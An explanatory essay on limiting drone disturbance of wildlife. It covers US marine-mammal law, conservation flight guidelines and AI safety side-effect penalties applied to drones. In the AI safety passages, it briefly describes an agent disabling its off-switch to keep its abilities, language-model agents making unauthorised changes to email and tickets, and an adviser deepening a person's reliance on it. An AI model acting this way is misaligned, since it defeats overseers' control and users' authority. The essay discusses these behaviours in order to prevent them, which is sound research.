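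Both definitions of Level B harassment list nursing, breeding, feeding, sheltering and migration as examples of behavioural patterns. The ordinary definition also lists breathing, while the other lists surfacing. According to NOAA Fisheries' *What does harassment mean under the Marine Mammal Protection Act?*, ordinary Level B harassment covers only acts that could not injure the animal.

The separate definition requires a more probable and larger disruption than the ordinary one. If a drone has a 10 per cent chance of making a seal pause briefly while nursing its pup, then on a plain reading the flight has the potential to disrupt nursing, so it could be Level B harassment under the ordinary definition. It would not meet the separate definition, because the disruption is unlikely and probably too small. The same flight could therefore count as harassment when made by a film-maker but not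 when made by a federal biologist.

Neither definition contains a number, and no autopilot can measure "potential to disturb". But a drone can keep to a numeric limit and still drive a colony of seals into the sea, which is very likely harassment under the statute whatever the drone's height. It can also break a height limit without disturbing anything, for example by flying low over an empty beach.

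The word "potential" is especially useful when disturbance leaves no visible sign, because nobody has to prove that a particular animal reacted, but it also makes the law very broad. In a draft bill quoted in the Manila Bulletin's *Republicans try to weaken 50-year-old law protecting whales, seals and polar bears* (2025), Representative Nick Begich of Alaska complains that the Act has "unduly and unnecessarily constrained government, tribes and the regulated community". According to The Wildlife Society's *Conservation, controversy and proposed changes to the MMPA*, the draft would replace "has the potential to injure/disturb" with "injures or disturbs". An enforcement agency would then need evidence of an actual effect, which is hard to get when a seal's heart races but the animal lies still. The existing wording was still in the U.S. Code in August 2026.

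The U.S. Code's provisions on Antarctica already contain something like the narrower form. They define harmful interference to include flying aircraft "in a manner that disturbs concentrations of birds or seals". This seems to require an actual disturbance, and it protects groups of animals but apparently not a lone seal.

### Where guidelines disagree

Most drone rules are meant to protect people. Velilla and colleagues note that European Union regulations focus on safety and privacy and protect wildlife only indirectly, by restricting flights over protected areas, so conservation groups and researchers have written their own guidance. The *Guía de buenas practicas en la utilización de drones/UAS* (2023), a Spanish guide for marine protected areas, notes that operating protocols vary as widely as drones' effects on animals and calls for a more uniform approach.

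The conservation group SEO/BirdLife proposed rules of this kind for Spain in 2026. *Los drones también pueden espantar aquello que intentan proteger* (H.M., 2026) reports that the rules cover drones and camera traps, and prohibit bait, artificial lights at night and anything else meant to provoke a behaviour or draw animals closer. They allow flights over nests only when there is no alternative. The guidance in *Drone use for raptor conservation and monitoring applications* (Werber and Hatzofe, 2025) relies more on an ecologist's judgement during the flight.

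| Guidance | Height | Long or repeated visits | If animals react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velilla and colleagues, for nesting seabirds | At least 50 m, or 10 m over cormorants and spoonbills if necessary | Leave time to recover after a disturbance | Stop if more than 10% are airborne |
| SEO/BirdLife, for wildlife in general | At least 20 m | No more than two days running over one area; hover over a nest for two minutes at most | Avoid manoeuvres that cause alarm or flight |
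| Werber and Hatzofe, for birds of prey | Adjust to the site and species | Keep exposure to the minimum | Fly slowly away or climb at once |

The difference between 20 and 50 metres matters because every flight at 20 metres disturbed the Sandwich terns. SEO/BirdLife also says that pilots should work out safe heights for each species beforehand. A pilot who read the guidance carefully would therefore not fly over terns at 20 metres, but an autopilot given only the general limit would do so.

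The guidelines also differ on how far away to take off. Werber and Hatzofe recommend at least 100 metres from the animals or nests, while Velilla and colleagues recommend more than 200, though they did not derive that figure from their own experiment.

SEO/BirdLife recommends the smallest and least powerful drone that can do the job. Velilla and colleagues found no significant difference in disturbance between drones weighing about 600 grams and about four kilograms, and they cite one earlier study in which smaller drones caused less disturbance and another in which they caused more. Size may still matter, because the two drones had similar shapes and sounds and there were few disturbances to compare. A small drone is still a sensible choice if it does not have to fly closer to get the same picture.

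For unfamiliar species, Werber and Hatzofe advise approaching gradually from far away, watching the animals and only then planning the mission. This could give a better limit for the site than any published table, but it exposes the animals to an extra flight, and the result depends on how well the observer interprets their behavior. Werber and Hatzofe also recommend that, before flying, the team write down thresholds for cancelling, which at least prevents people from adjusting their standards when they are close to getting their footage.

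### What fixed limits miss, and why people use them

In the Wadden Sea results, birds of the same species reacted much more often at one colony than at another. Black-headed gulls reacted to none of 103 flights at one colony on the island of Texel but to 5 of 15 at one on Griend, which is more remote. Common terns reacted to 6 per cent of flights at that Texel colony and to 30 per cent on Griend. The Texel birds live near roads and houses and may be more used to people. A researcher who tested the gulls only on Texel would have found no reaction distance and might have recommended a limit far too short for Griend.

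Velilla and colleagues recommend that a pilot near a mixed colony follow the limit for its most sensitive species. They also advise checking for birds such as oystercatchers, which may not be nesting there but could take off first and alarm the rest. An autopilot can apply the strictest listed limit only if someone has entered which species are present, and a passing flock of oystercatchers will not be in that data.

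A limit for each drone may also fail when several fly together. Pairs of drones provoked stronger reactions from zebras in Kenya than single drones did, even when both flew at 60 metres or higher. Werber and Hatzofe expect drone swarms to be useful both for surveys and for scaring birds away from dangerous structures. A swarm could act as a deterrent even if every drone in it kept to a 50-metre limit.

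Fixed limits can also be too strict. About 94 per cent of flights towards a black-headed gull colony caused no disturbance by the 10 per cent standard, although all the flights were at 50 metres or lower. A 110-metre limit would rule out all of them to prevent the few that disturbed the birds. A biologist who needs to see whether a nest contains eggs could then be left with no data, or have to send someone in on foot.

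Limits on a drone's position are easier to apply and enforce than limits on animals' reactions. A warden who wasn't there can compare the flight log with a map to see whether the drone crossed a boundary. The pilot knows before take-off what is allowed, the autopilot can keep the drone within the boundary, and nobody has to judge whether an animal is alarmed. A drone that backs off when enough animals raise their heads needs software that counts raised heads reliably, whereas a height limit needs only an altimeter and a map of the ground.

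This advantage is greatest for animals that stay in one place, because a team can draw a boundary around a colony once and use it all season. With a moving herd, the autopilot can only estimate where the boundary should be.

Limits on position can also prevent a disturbance. A rule based on the animals' reaction, such as retreating when 10 per cent of a colony is airborne, can only shorten a disturbance that has already begun. Applying that percentage also requires a count of the whole colony, since 30 airborne birds are 10 per cent of 300 but only 1 per cent of 3,000. Retreating may itself alarm the animals, particularly if the drone climbs hard and gets louder. It seems best to use a distance limit by default and a reaction rule for when that limit turns out to be wrong.

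### Limits on cumulative exposure

A drone can disturb a colony all summer even if each flight stays within every per-flight limit. Werber and Hatzofe warn that stress and memory may outlast a flight and that repetition may make the effects worse. A limit on cumulative exposure restricts the total exposure over many flights.

SEO/BirdLife's two-day limit on consecutive flying days is easy to check, but as reported it would allow a team to fly for two days, rest for one and repeat this all season. It also doesn't limit the number of flights in a day. The seabird experiment's protocol allowed up to eight series of seven flights over a colony in one day, although after a disturbance it required the birds to have been settled for at least ten minutes before the next flight.

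A running total of exposure could close these gaps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each day of flying adds 10 points to a colony's total, that half of the total fades overnight and that the limit is 15. The total is 10 after the first day's flights and 5 + 10 = 15 after the second. A third day would bring it to 17.5, so the team has to rest. It can fly on the fourth day, when the total reaches 13.75, but not on the fifth, when flying would bring it to 16.9. The team can therefore fly two days in a row at the start but can't keep repeating two days on and one day off.

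The points could also depend on distance and time, so that an hour far away counted as much as a few minutes close by. But nobody knows how to weigh distance against time, or how quickly the effect of exposure fades. The heart rates of the Minnesota bears usually recovered within minutes, but a fast recovery does not show that the bear has forgotten the drone. Adding up the points from repeated flights could also overstate or understate the disturbance, because some animals get used to the flights while others become more nervous.

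The total should also be kept for each group of animals, rather than for each operator or area. If each operator keeps a separate total, three teams can visit the same colony on different days and all comply. If the total is kept by area, a drone can follow one herd from area to area without using up the allowance in any of them. Keeping a total for each group requires operators to share their flight records and be able to recognise when they are observing the same herd.

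The Marine Mammal Protection Act already contains a shared limit of this kind, though for deaths and other removals and not for disturbance. For each stock, it defines a "potential biological removal level":

minimum population estimate × ½ × maximum growth rate × recovery factor.

The recovery factor lies between 0.1 and 1. With a population estimate of 10,000 animals, a growth rate of 12 per cent a year and a recovery factor of 0.5, the level is 300 animals a year. Officials compare this level with the total number of deaths that people directly cause. Because the formula uses a minimum estimate of the population, poor data usually lead to a lower level, which gives people who want a higher one a reason to pay for better surveys.

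A similar allowance for disturbance would require converting flights into reduced feeding, lower survival or fewer young, which biologists cannot yet do for most species. Until they can, a cap on total days or minutes of flying near the animals is a cruder substitute, but operators can calculate those totals.

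## Side-effect penalties and objectives that ignore the animal

A written limit covers only the kinds of disturbance its writers thought of. AI safety researchers have worked on a more general approach that penalises a system for changing its surroundings in ways its task does not require, so nobody has to list every bad change beforehand.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the system a total reward at each step of

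r − β × d(c, b).

Here r is the reward for the task, c is the current state of the world, b is a baseline state, d measures how far c deviates from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. A robot crossing a room gains only a little time by walking through a vase, so a modest penalty makes it go around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, which a flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh a penalty.

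The designer of a side-effect penalty has to choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) review the difficulties with all three in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, and most of these difficulties arise when a drone operates near birds.

### Three baselines for a drone over a flock

Suppose a drone films shorebirds feeding on a mudflat, and the deviation is the number of birds that are not in their baseline positions.

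The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the state of the world when the drone took off. When the tide comes in, the birds leave for higher ground, as they would without the drone, but the drone still incurs a penalty for each bird. It can reduce the penalty by driving them back. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In one of their tests, a program moving around a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt, which stopped a customer from eating it. Eating the dish would have irreversibly changed the starting state.

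The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the drone had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the drone is no longer penalized for changes caused by the tide. But suppose the drone scares the flock, which settles 200 metres away. The drone now incurs a penalty on every step until the birds are back where they would otherwise have been, so it has an incentive to drive them there, disturbing them again. This is called offsetting. In a simulated example, a program earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break because the vase would have broken had the program done nothing. Some offsetting is useful, however. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it again. Similarly, a drone that has come too near a nest should move away.

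The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the drone had acted as it did up to its latest step and then done nothing. After a flush, the flock's new position immediately becomes part of the baseline, so the drone is penalized for the flush only once and gains nothing by herding the birds back. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

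The weakness of this penalty is that it depends on how the designer defines doing nothing. A drone in the air cannot safely switch off its motors, so the designer would probably define doing nothing as hovering. A drone that hovers beside the flock would then incur no penalty, however long it stayed and however much its noise bothered the birds, because the calculation compares hovering with hovering. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a self-driving car. On a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so the car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. For a drone, a better default might be to fly home by a quiet route, which would penalize every extra second near the flock. Even that default starts with the drone already in the air, whereas the baseline in the non-interference condition is a world where nobody sent it out.

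A stepwise baseline alone misses delayed reactions. If the birds take off ten seconds after the movement that alarmed them, the baseline already includes their alarm by then. The designer therefore needs a model that predicts, at each step, what the flock would do over the next few minutes with and without the action. These predictions usually assume that the system does nothing afterwards, so a drone starting a smooth turn away from the flock would be judged as if it stopped halfway through and hovered.

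A step-by-step comparison can also miss slow changes. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser whose messages gradually make a person more likely to follow its advice. The paper measures the adviser's power by how far it can shift the course of events from what would happen without it, in total variation distance. A message can deepen the person's reliance while recommending only what the person would have done anyway, so a check on each message's immediate effect would miss the change. Similarly, a step-by-step check would miss the effect of drone flights that leave the birds' behaviour unchanged today but teach them to ignore drones.

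### Measuring deviation without listing what matters

Counting misplaced birds works only if the designer has thought of the birds. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that would apply to vases, boxes and anything else, so they based theirs on which states of the world the system can still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies the system could follow. The discount γ is above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.9 and y is always two steps away, the reachability is 0.81. If γ is 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and R is simply the highest achievable probability of ever getting to y. This is undiscounted reachability.

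Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

d(c, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0),

where S is the set of all possible states, |S| is their number and the sum runs over every y in S. Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses count. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage. A simpler measure, based only on whether the system could return to the baseline, gave the maximum penalty in both cases.

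Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a list of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the system could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and the sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The system then maximises

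R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is now the task reward and λ is the weight. The division keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Gains count as well as losses because of the off-switch. A system about to be shut down could preserve its abilities by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that.

The auxiliary goals don't have to be related to the task. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, usually 30, though five were enough to prevent side effects in some tests. The idea is that an action with large effects will probably make many goals easier or harder to achieve, including goals nobody wrote down. The method passed all five of their tests when it used a stepwise baseline and predictions of delayed effects. These tests included not wedging a crate in a corner and not bumping into a pedestrian.

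These are early results from gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which a program moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between every pair of states and used a perfect simulator to find the baseline. Nobody has a perfect simulator of a flock, and a drone also has to estimate where the birds are. For cases where the state must be estimated, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which concerns systems that accept correction, calculates an attainable-utility term from the system's beliefs about the world. But if a bird freezes and the drone's beliefs about it do not change, this term will not reflect the bird's alarm.

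### Setting the weight

Designers often start with a high weight, at which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that one reduction may take the system straight from useless to harmful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight during use instead:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is the loss just observed, such as 1 for a disturbance and 0 for none, α is the highest acceptable average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after a loss and slightly less cautious after each step without one. In a text-based adventure game with a target of 10 per cent for avoidable ethical violations, the actual rate was 10.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without the penalty.

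The method guarantees that the long-run loss stays within the target, provided some default action is harmless and the controller observes the losses. Hidden disturbance violates the second condition. If the target is 5 per cent of flights and the controller detects one disturbance in four, the recorded rate can settle at 5 per cent while the true rate is 20 per cent. Overman and Bayati's analysis of noisy feedback shows that random errors do little harm if they average to zero, but missed disturbances all push λ in the same direction, towards less cautious behaviour.

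### The flushing flock

Suppose the drone swoops over a resting flock. Every bird takes off, and the flock circles for five minutes before settling where it was. This is an obvious disturbance, but neither general measure handles it well.

Undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of exactly zero for flushing the birds, because the drone can still bring about every state it could before the flush, if necessary by waiting for the birds to land. The penalty would be positive only if something permanent had changed, such as a broken egg, or the birds' memory of the drone if the designer had included that in the state.

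With a discount, the delay does count. A flush might make the drone wait five minutes for a settled-flock state that it could otherwise have reached almost at once. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a second, the wait multiplies that state's reachability by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, a loss of 95 per cent. If each step lasts a minute, the factor is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, a loss of only 5 per cent, although the birds are just as disturbed. A designer who chooses γ and the step length for other reasons is therefore also setting the penalty for a flush, probably without realising it.

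For attainable utility preservation, suppose that the auxiliary goals are to reach the far end of the site, photograph a lighthouse and return with a full battery. With invented figures, let their Q-values be 10, 8 and 6 if the drone hovers, and 10.1, 7.9 and 6 if it swoops. The penalty is 0.2, and with λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used, the drone loses

0.67 × 0.2 / 24 ≈ 0.006.

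It would lose the same amount if there were no birds at all.

Random goals help less than one might expect. Each goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of drone position and flock state. While the flock is in the air, the drone cannot collect the rewards that require a settled flock. But if it has 1,000 positions to choose from, the best one will give a reward of almost 1 whether the flock is settled or flying. Ignoring travel time, the best rewards in the two cases differ by only about 0.001 on average. Random goals probably work better in gridworlds because there are fewer positions and many of the side effects are permanent.

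Both measures miss the flush because they track what the drone can do rather than what has happened to the birds. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of attainable utility preservation, that the futures it protects are "the agent's own options". The paper proposes limiting harm to others first and letting the system pursue its own objective only within that limit.

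### What the measure has to include

The designer could add an auxiliary goal that depends on the birds, such as photographing the flock on the ground. If the Q-value for this goal is 10 when the drone hovers and 4 when it swoops, the total penalty rises to 6.2 and the loss to 0.67 × 6.2 / 34, or about 0.12, which is some 20 times the earlier loss. But a flock too frightened to move would fully satisfy this goal.

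A more direct option is to measure features of the flock, such as the share of birds in the air or their heart rates, and penalise departures from the predicted baseline. Overman and Bayati's version allows this because it replaces the Q-values with any scores the designer chooses, including an ecologist's estimate of alarm. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted courses, because in a chaotic environment almost any action changes the details. A bird that lands a metre to the left because the air moved should not count as a disturbance. A penalty that compares the probabilities of flock features is very close to the distance in the non-interference condition.

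Someone still has to choose which features the impact measure uses. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If the AI measured impact by the mass displaced, killing every human would look trivial by comparison. Similarly, a measure based on the distance birds fly would count five minutes of circling as a much larger impact than one abandoned nest.

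So the specification problem returns in a smaller form. If the model can predict the effects of things that alarm a flock, such as a drone's shadow, a sudden climb or a change in pitch, the designer does not have to list them, but still has to decide which effects count and how much. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant's controller minimises the mass of its waste and therefore chooses a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not fix this. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning those weights from human feedback. Designers could also learn them from the animals' reactions.

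Researchers testing AI agents that use office software have also needed a list. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. To detect these changes, the researchers had to list the permitted changes for every task, specifying, for instance, that a request to answer a customer's email does not authorise a comment on the linked internal ticket.

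*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects as changes to designated parts of the outside world that the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse by itself. Flushing a flock of birds would qualify, since a drone cannot make them land again, but only if someone had designated the flock as one of those parts.

Explicitly penalising a specific harm can usefully reduce it without eliminating it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favours for one team that sometimes damaged the work of an absent one. When that damage was penalised, the harmful share of the favours designed as traps fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, while the overall rate of favours fell only moderately, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

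A general penalty is still worth having alongside a specific one for disturbance. It could cover permanent damage that nobody thought to list, such as a crushed nest.

### Cutting the path through the animal

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy for a motivated system to influence harmfully. Their main example is a person's preferences, which a recommendation program can shift to make its own job easier. An animal's behaviour is also delicate in this sense. No biologist can specify the right amount of grazing, because it is however much the animal would have grazed if left undisturbed.

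Instead of trying to reward the correct behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues remove the system's incentive to influence it. They draw a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. The drone's action affects its own position and the animals, and both affect the footage, which determines the reward. The drone can have an incentive to control the animals only if a path runs from its action, through the animals, to its reward. The method calculates the reward as if that path were cut:

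1. Divide the state of the world into the delicate part, here the animals' positions and behaviour, and the rest, such as the drone's position and battery.
2. Choose a default action, such as keeping well away, and predict what the animals would do if the drone took it.
3. For each action the drone might take, predict the rest of the world as usual, but insert the default prediction for the animals.
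4. Calculate the reward from this combination, and train the drone to prefer the action with the highest result.
5. After the drone acts, observe what the animals actually did and repeat the process from there.

An ordinary system maximises the average of U(a, Zₐ), where U is the total reward, a is the action and Zₐ is what the animals do in response to a. The path-specific objective is the average of U(a, Z₀), where Z₀ is what they would do under the default action. Z₀ must not depend on a, even indirectly, or the action would again affect the reward through the animals' behaviour.

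Farquhar and colleagues suggest predicting Z₀ by simulating a policy the designer trusts, which is the best option, by using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or by assuming that it does not change. Experiments alone cannot determine Z₀ over more than one step, because no real flight combines one action by the drone with the animals' response to a different action. The designer still needs a model of the undisturbed animals, so the method does not avoid the baseline problem.

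In their simplest test, a program tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. The long path earns 1 point, while pushing the person into a river and taking the short path earns 10. An ordinary program pushes the person. The path-specific program calculates every reward as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path, because it still responds to the actual state of the world.

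*Human Control* (2023) describes an earlier special case, in which a system prepares for a possible shutdown but plans as if its actions could not affect the likelihood of one. *MONA* (2025) applies the same causal test to a training method that gives a system no incentive to control anything beyond the current step. A drone trained this way would have no reason to spend ten minutes driving a herd into better light, but it might still make a sudden move to improve the next frame.

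### A noisy drone with no motive

Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to affect it badly. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They add that stability is hard to prove, although a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

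There are plenty of examples of systems disturbing wild animals without gaining anything from their reactions, including the drones that disturbed some bird colonies in the Wadden Sea experiment. Farquhar and colleagues found instability when they tested a simulated recommendation program. Cutting the path slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that researchers have traditionally classed influence that a system's training did not account for as an "accidental side-effect", and it uses a broader definition of incentive partly for that reason.

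Cutting the path can make a drone more likely to disturb animals. An ordinary drone that needs good footage has some reason not to frighten its subjects, because they may run out of view. A drone with a path-specific objective has no such reason, since it plans as if the animals will carry on as before whatever it does. The table gives invented scores for filming a herd that would stay in the shade if left alone. The footage scores zero if the herd flees.

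| Drone's action | What the herd does | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film from 60 m | Stays | 5 | 5 |
| Film from 30 m | Flees 30% of the time | 5.6 | 8 |
| Film from 10 m | Flees 80% of the time | 2 | 10 |
| Drive the herd into the sun and film it | Moves into the sun | 9 | 3 |

The ordinary drone herds the animals into better light. The path-specific drone does not, because it calculates that trying to herd them would leave them in the shade and give it a worse angle. The method would also stop a drone from startling hidden animals to make them easier to count, or from provoking alert postures to score well in a vigilance study. But the path-specific drone films from 10 metres, where the herd usually flees. If herding were impossible, the ordinary drone would stay at 30 metres and cause less disturbance.

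The protection against herding also depends on how engineers choose among the trained drones. If they train ten drones this way and keep the one with the best real footage, they may select one that happens to herd animals. In the recommendation test, Farquhar and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using the default preferences in the scores that decided which programs to copy.

Adding a penalty for frightened animals to the drone's reward would not change its choice. The reward is calculated as if the animals behaved as they would under the default action, so the penalty never applies. The engineer has to calculate the penalty separately, from how the herd is likely to respond. With a penalty of 20 points for displacing the herd, the four path-specific scores become 5, 2, −6 and −17, and the drone films from 60 metres. With a penalty of 5 points, they become 5, 6.5, 6 and −2, and the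 drone moves in to 30 metres. A well-chosen minimum distance would also work, and the engineer would not have to decide how many points to deduct for frightening the herd.

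## Learning to avoid disturbance from animals' reactions

In the example of the herd in the shade, a penalty of 20 points for displacing the animals kept the drone at 60 metres, and a penalty of 5 let it move in to 30. Few biologists could say which penalty is right, but they may be able to say how often a drone should be allowed to frighten a herd. An engineer can set that as a limit and use training to find the penalty that meets it. Training then requires a measure of disturbance, and the obvious evidence is how the animals react.

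### A limit and its price

The standard way to write this down is as a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states (such as the positions of the drone and the herd), actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and two numbers for each step: the information gained, I, and the disturbance caused, D. The best policy is the one that

maximises E[Σ I] subject to E[Σ D] ≤ d,

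where each sum runs over the steps of a flight, E is the average over flights and d is the limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If a herd's reaction depends on how many drones it has already met, that number has to be part of the state.

Some drone systems seek a good view of an animal but have no limits on disturbance. *Autonomous UAV Navigation for Individual Wildlife Re-Identification* (Sun, Berger-Wolf and Kline, 2026) describes software that identifies zebras by their stripes. It turns the drone until it has a side view of a zebra, then flies forward until the animal fills at least 500 × 500 pixels. In four of seven old recordings, the software never found a large enough zebra, and the animals averaged about 115 pixels wide. A real drone would have had to fly to less than a quarter of its distance from the animal, or zoom in more than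 four times. Sun and colleagues leave limits on disturbance to future work and say that the system needs them before wide use in the field.

To add the limit, engineers usually multiply the disturbance by a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and train the drone to maximise

E[Σ I] − λ E[Σ D].

λ is a price, the amount of information the drone must gain to justify one more unit of disturbance. After each round of training, the program adjusts λ much as Overman and Bayati's method adjusts its weight, raising it if average disturbance was above d and lowering it, though never below zero, if it was under.

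Suppose that a drone can film a herd from three distances, with these invented figures:

| Distance | Information | Chance the herd flees | Prices at which this is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 5 | 2% | 37.5 to 250 |
| 40 m | 8 | 10% | 6.7 to 37.5 |
| 20 m | 10 | 40% | Below 6.7 |

If the penalty for frightening the herd is above 250, the drone's best option is not to fly. Suppose the drone may frighten the herd on at most 5 per cent of flights. A penalty of 30 is then too low, because the drone films from 40 metres and frightens the herd twice as often as allowed. A penalty of 40 keeps it at 80 metres, well within the limit. At exactly 37.5 the two distances are equally good, and the drone can reach the limit without exceeding it by filming from 40 metres on three flights in eight and from 80 metres on the rest.

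With a fixed penalty, the amount of disturbance depends on how valuable the footage is. If a rare behaviour made all footage of the herd worth three times as much, a drone with a fixed penalty of 40 would move in from 80 metres to 40, and the chance of frightening the herd would rise from 2 to 10 per cent. With a 5 per cent limit on average disturbance, the penalty would rise with the value of the footage, and average disturbance would stay within the limit.

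However, a limit on an average does not protect the herd on any particular flight. A hard constraint, such as "never closer than 40 metres", applies to every flight, however valuable the footage is. It also works from the first day, whereas λ may start too low and reach the right value only after the drone has frightened many animals. The distance rule in *ConservationBots* falls between the two because it caps the probability of coming too close on each planned path. A designer can combine these approaches by using a hard minimum distance, a strict limit on stampedes and a looser one on raised heads, with a separate multiplier for each limit.

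### Counting raised heads

Kline and colleagues designed a measure that could serve as D for herds on open ground. Their software finds each animal in a video frame, classifies its behaviour and calculates a vigilance score,

S = (1/N) Σ wᵢ,

where N is the number of animals it detects with enough confidence, and wᵢ is 1 if animal i has its head up and 0 otherwise. S is therefore the share of the visible herd with raised heads. The pilot chooses a threshold, θ. The display is green while S is below half of θ, yellow from there up to θ, and red with a chime above it. If S stays above θ for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts flashing.

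Kline and colleagues suggest a vigilance threshold, θ, of about 0.5 for habituated herds near research stations and 0.2 for herds that are not used to drones. They used 0.3 in their own analysis. Although the system has learned to recognise postures, a person still sets θ and the pilot can adjust it during the flight. They argue that no fixed policy can allow for everything that affects vigilance, such as young animals, the time of day or a recent fright.

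In a small herd, the score moves in large steps. With five zebras, one raised head gives a score of 0.2, which equals the threshold for unhabituated herds. That triggers a red alert under the paper's pseudocode, which requires S to be at least θ, but not under its main text, which requires S to exceed θ. Ordinary scanning would also set off alerts. If each of five undisturbed zebras had its head up a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more heads would be up in about 8 per cent of frames, enough to pass a threshold of 0.3. The software alerts the pilot only after three such frames in a row, but three frames last a tenth of a second, so this rule filters out flickers in the classifier's output but very few real glances.

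The seven recorded missions had two kinds of control. People flew three of them by hand in Kenya. In the other four, three in Ohio and one in Kenya, software tracked the herd while a person supervised. The animals fled in four missions:

| Mission | Time from first alert to flight | Time spent running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 s | 19 s |
| 2 | 22 s | 18 s |
| 3 | 38 s | 51 s |
| 4 | 91 s | 9 s |

The software processes a frame in about 24 milliseconds on a graphics processor, so even the shortest warning would leave a pilot plenty of time to stop. But these figures do not show how often a red alert comes on when the animals are not about to flee, and a pilot who gets many false alerts will start to ignore them.

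Kline and colleagues also estimated how much footage the alerts would save:

| Method | Usable frames, whole mission | Usable frames, sampling phase | Average mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual piloting | 71.9% | 94.8% | 11 min 58 s |
| Automatic tracking without alerts | 81.4% | 98.2% | 4 min 18 s |
| Automatic tracking with alerts (projected) | 82.8% | 97.0% | 7 min 35 s |

The last row comes from a simulation of pilot responses on old footage. The researchers assumed that a pilot paused or retreated for five seconds whenever S passed the threshold, then resumed once S had stayed below it for five frames. Because these pauses were simulated, the footage does not show how the zebras would have reacted to them, and Kline and colleagues say they cannot tell whether stopping earlier would have prevented the animals from fleeing. A frame also counts as usable only if S is within the threshold,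 so the same score is used to trigger the alerts and to judge their benefit.

Most of the improvement over manual piloting appears without any alerts. Automatic tracking alone reached 81.4 per cent and did slightly better than the projected system in the sampling phase. The manual missions still produced the most usable video, roughly 8.6 minutes each against a projected 6.3, because they lasted longer. There were only seven missions, over different species at different sites, so these differences are weak evidence about the methods.

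The paper is also inconsistent about which behaviour it scored. The text gives raised heads a weight of 1, but the table of symbols gives that weight to running and zero to everything else. A score based on running could hardly be used to predict that a herd is about to run. The reported average of 14 seconds of adverse behaviour under manual piloting looks more like time spent running than time spent alert, so the paper may have used both weightings. But if the missions have the same numbers in both of the paper's lists, the three manual missions contained 88 seconds of running, an average of 29 seconds rather than 14. For automatic tracking, the text gives an average of 0.3 seconds of adverse behaviour and the table gives 2.

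For a learning drone, the penalty assigned to each animal reaction would matter a great deal. Penalizing raised heads would encourage the drone to back off early, while penalizing only running would let it alarm the herd as long as the animals didn't run. Kline and colleagues plan to slow the drone's approach automatically as vigilance rises, and they want to test in field trials whether this prevents the animals from fleeing or only delays their escape.

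### Training on simulated animals

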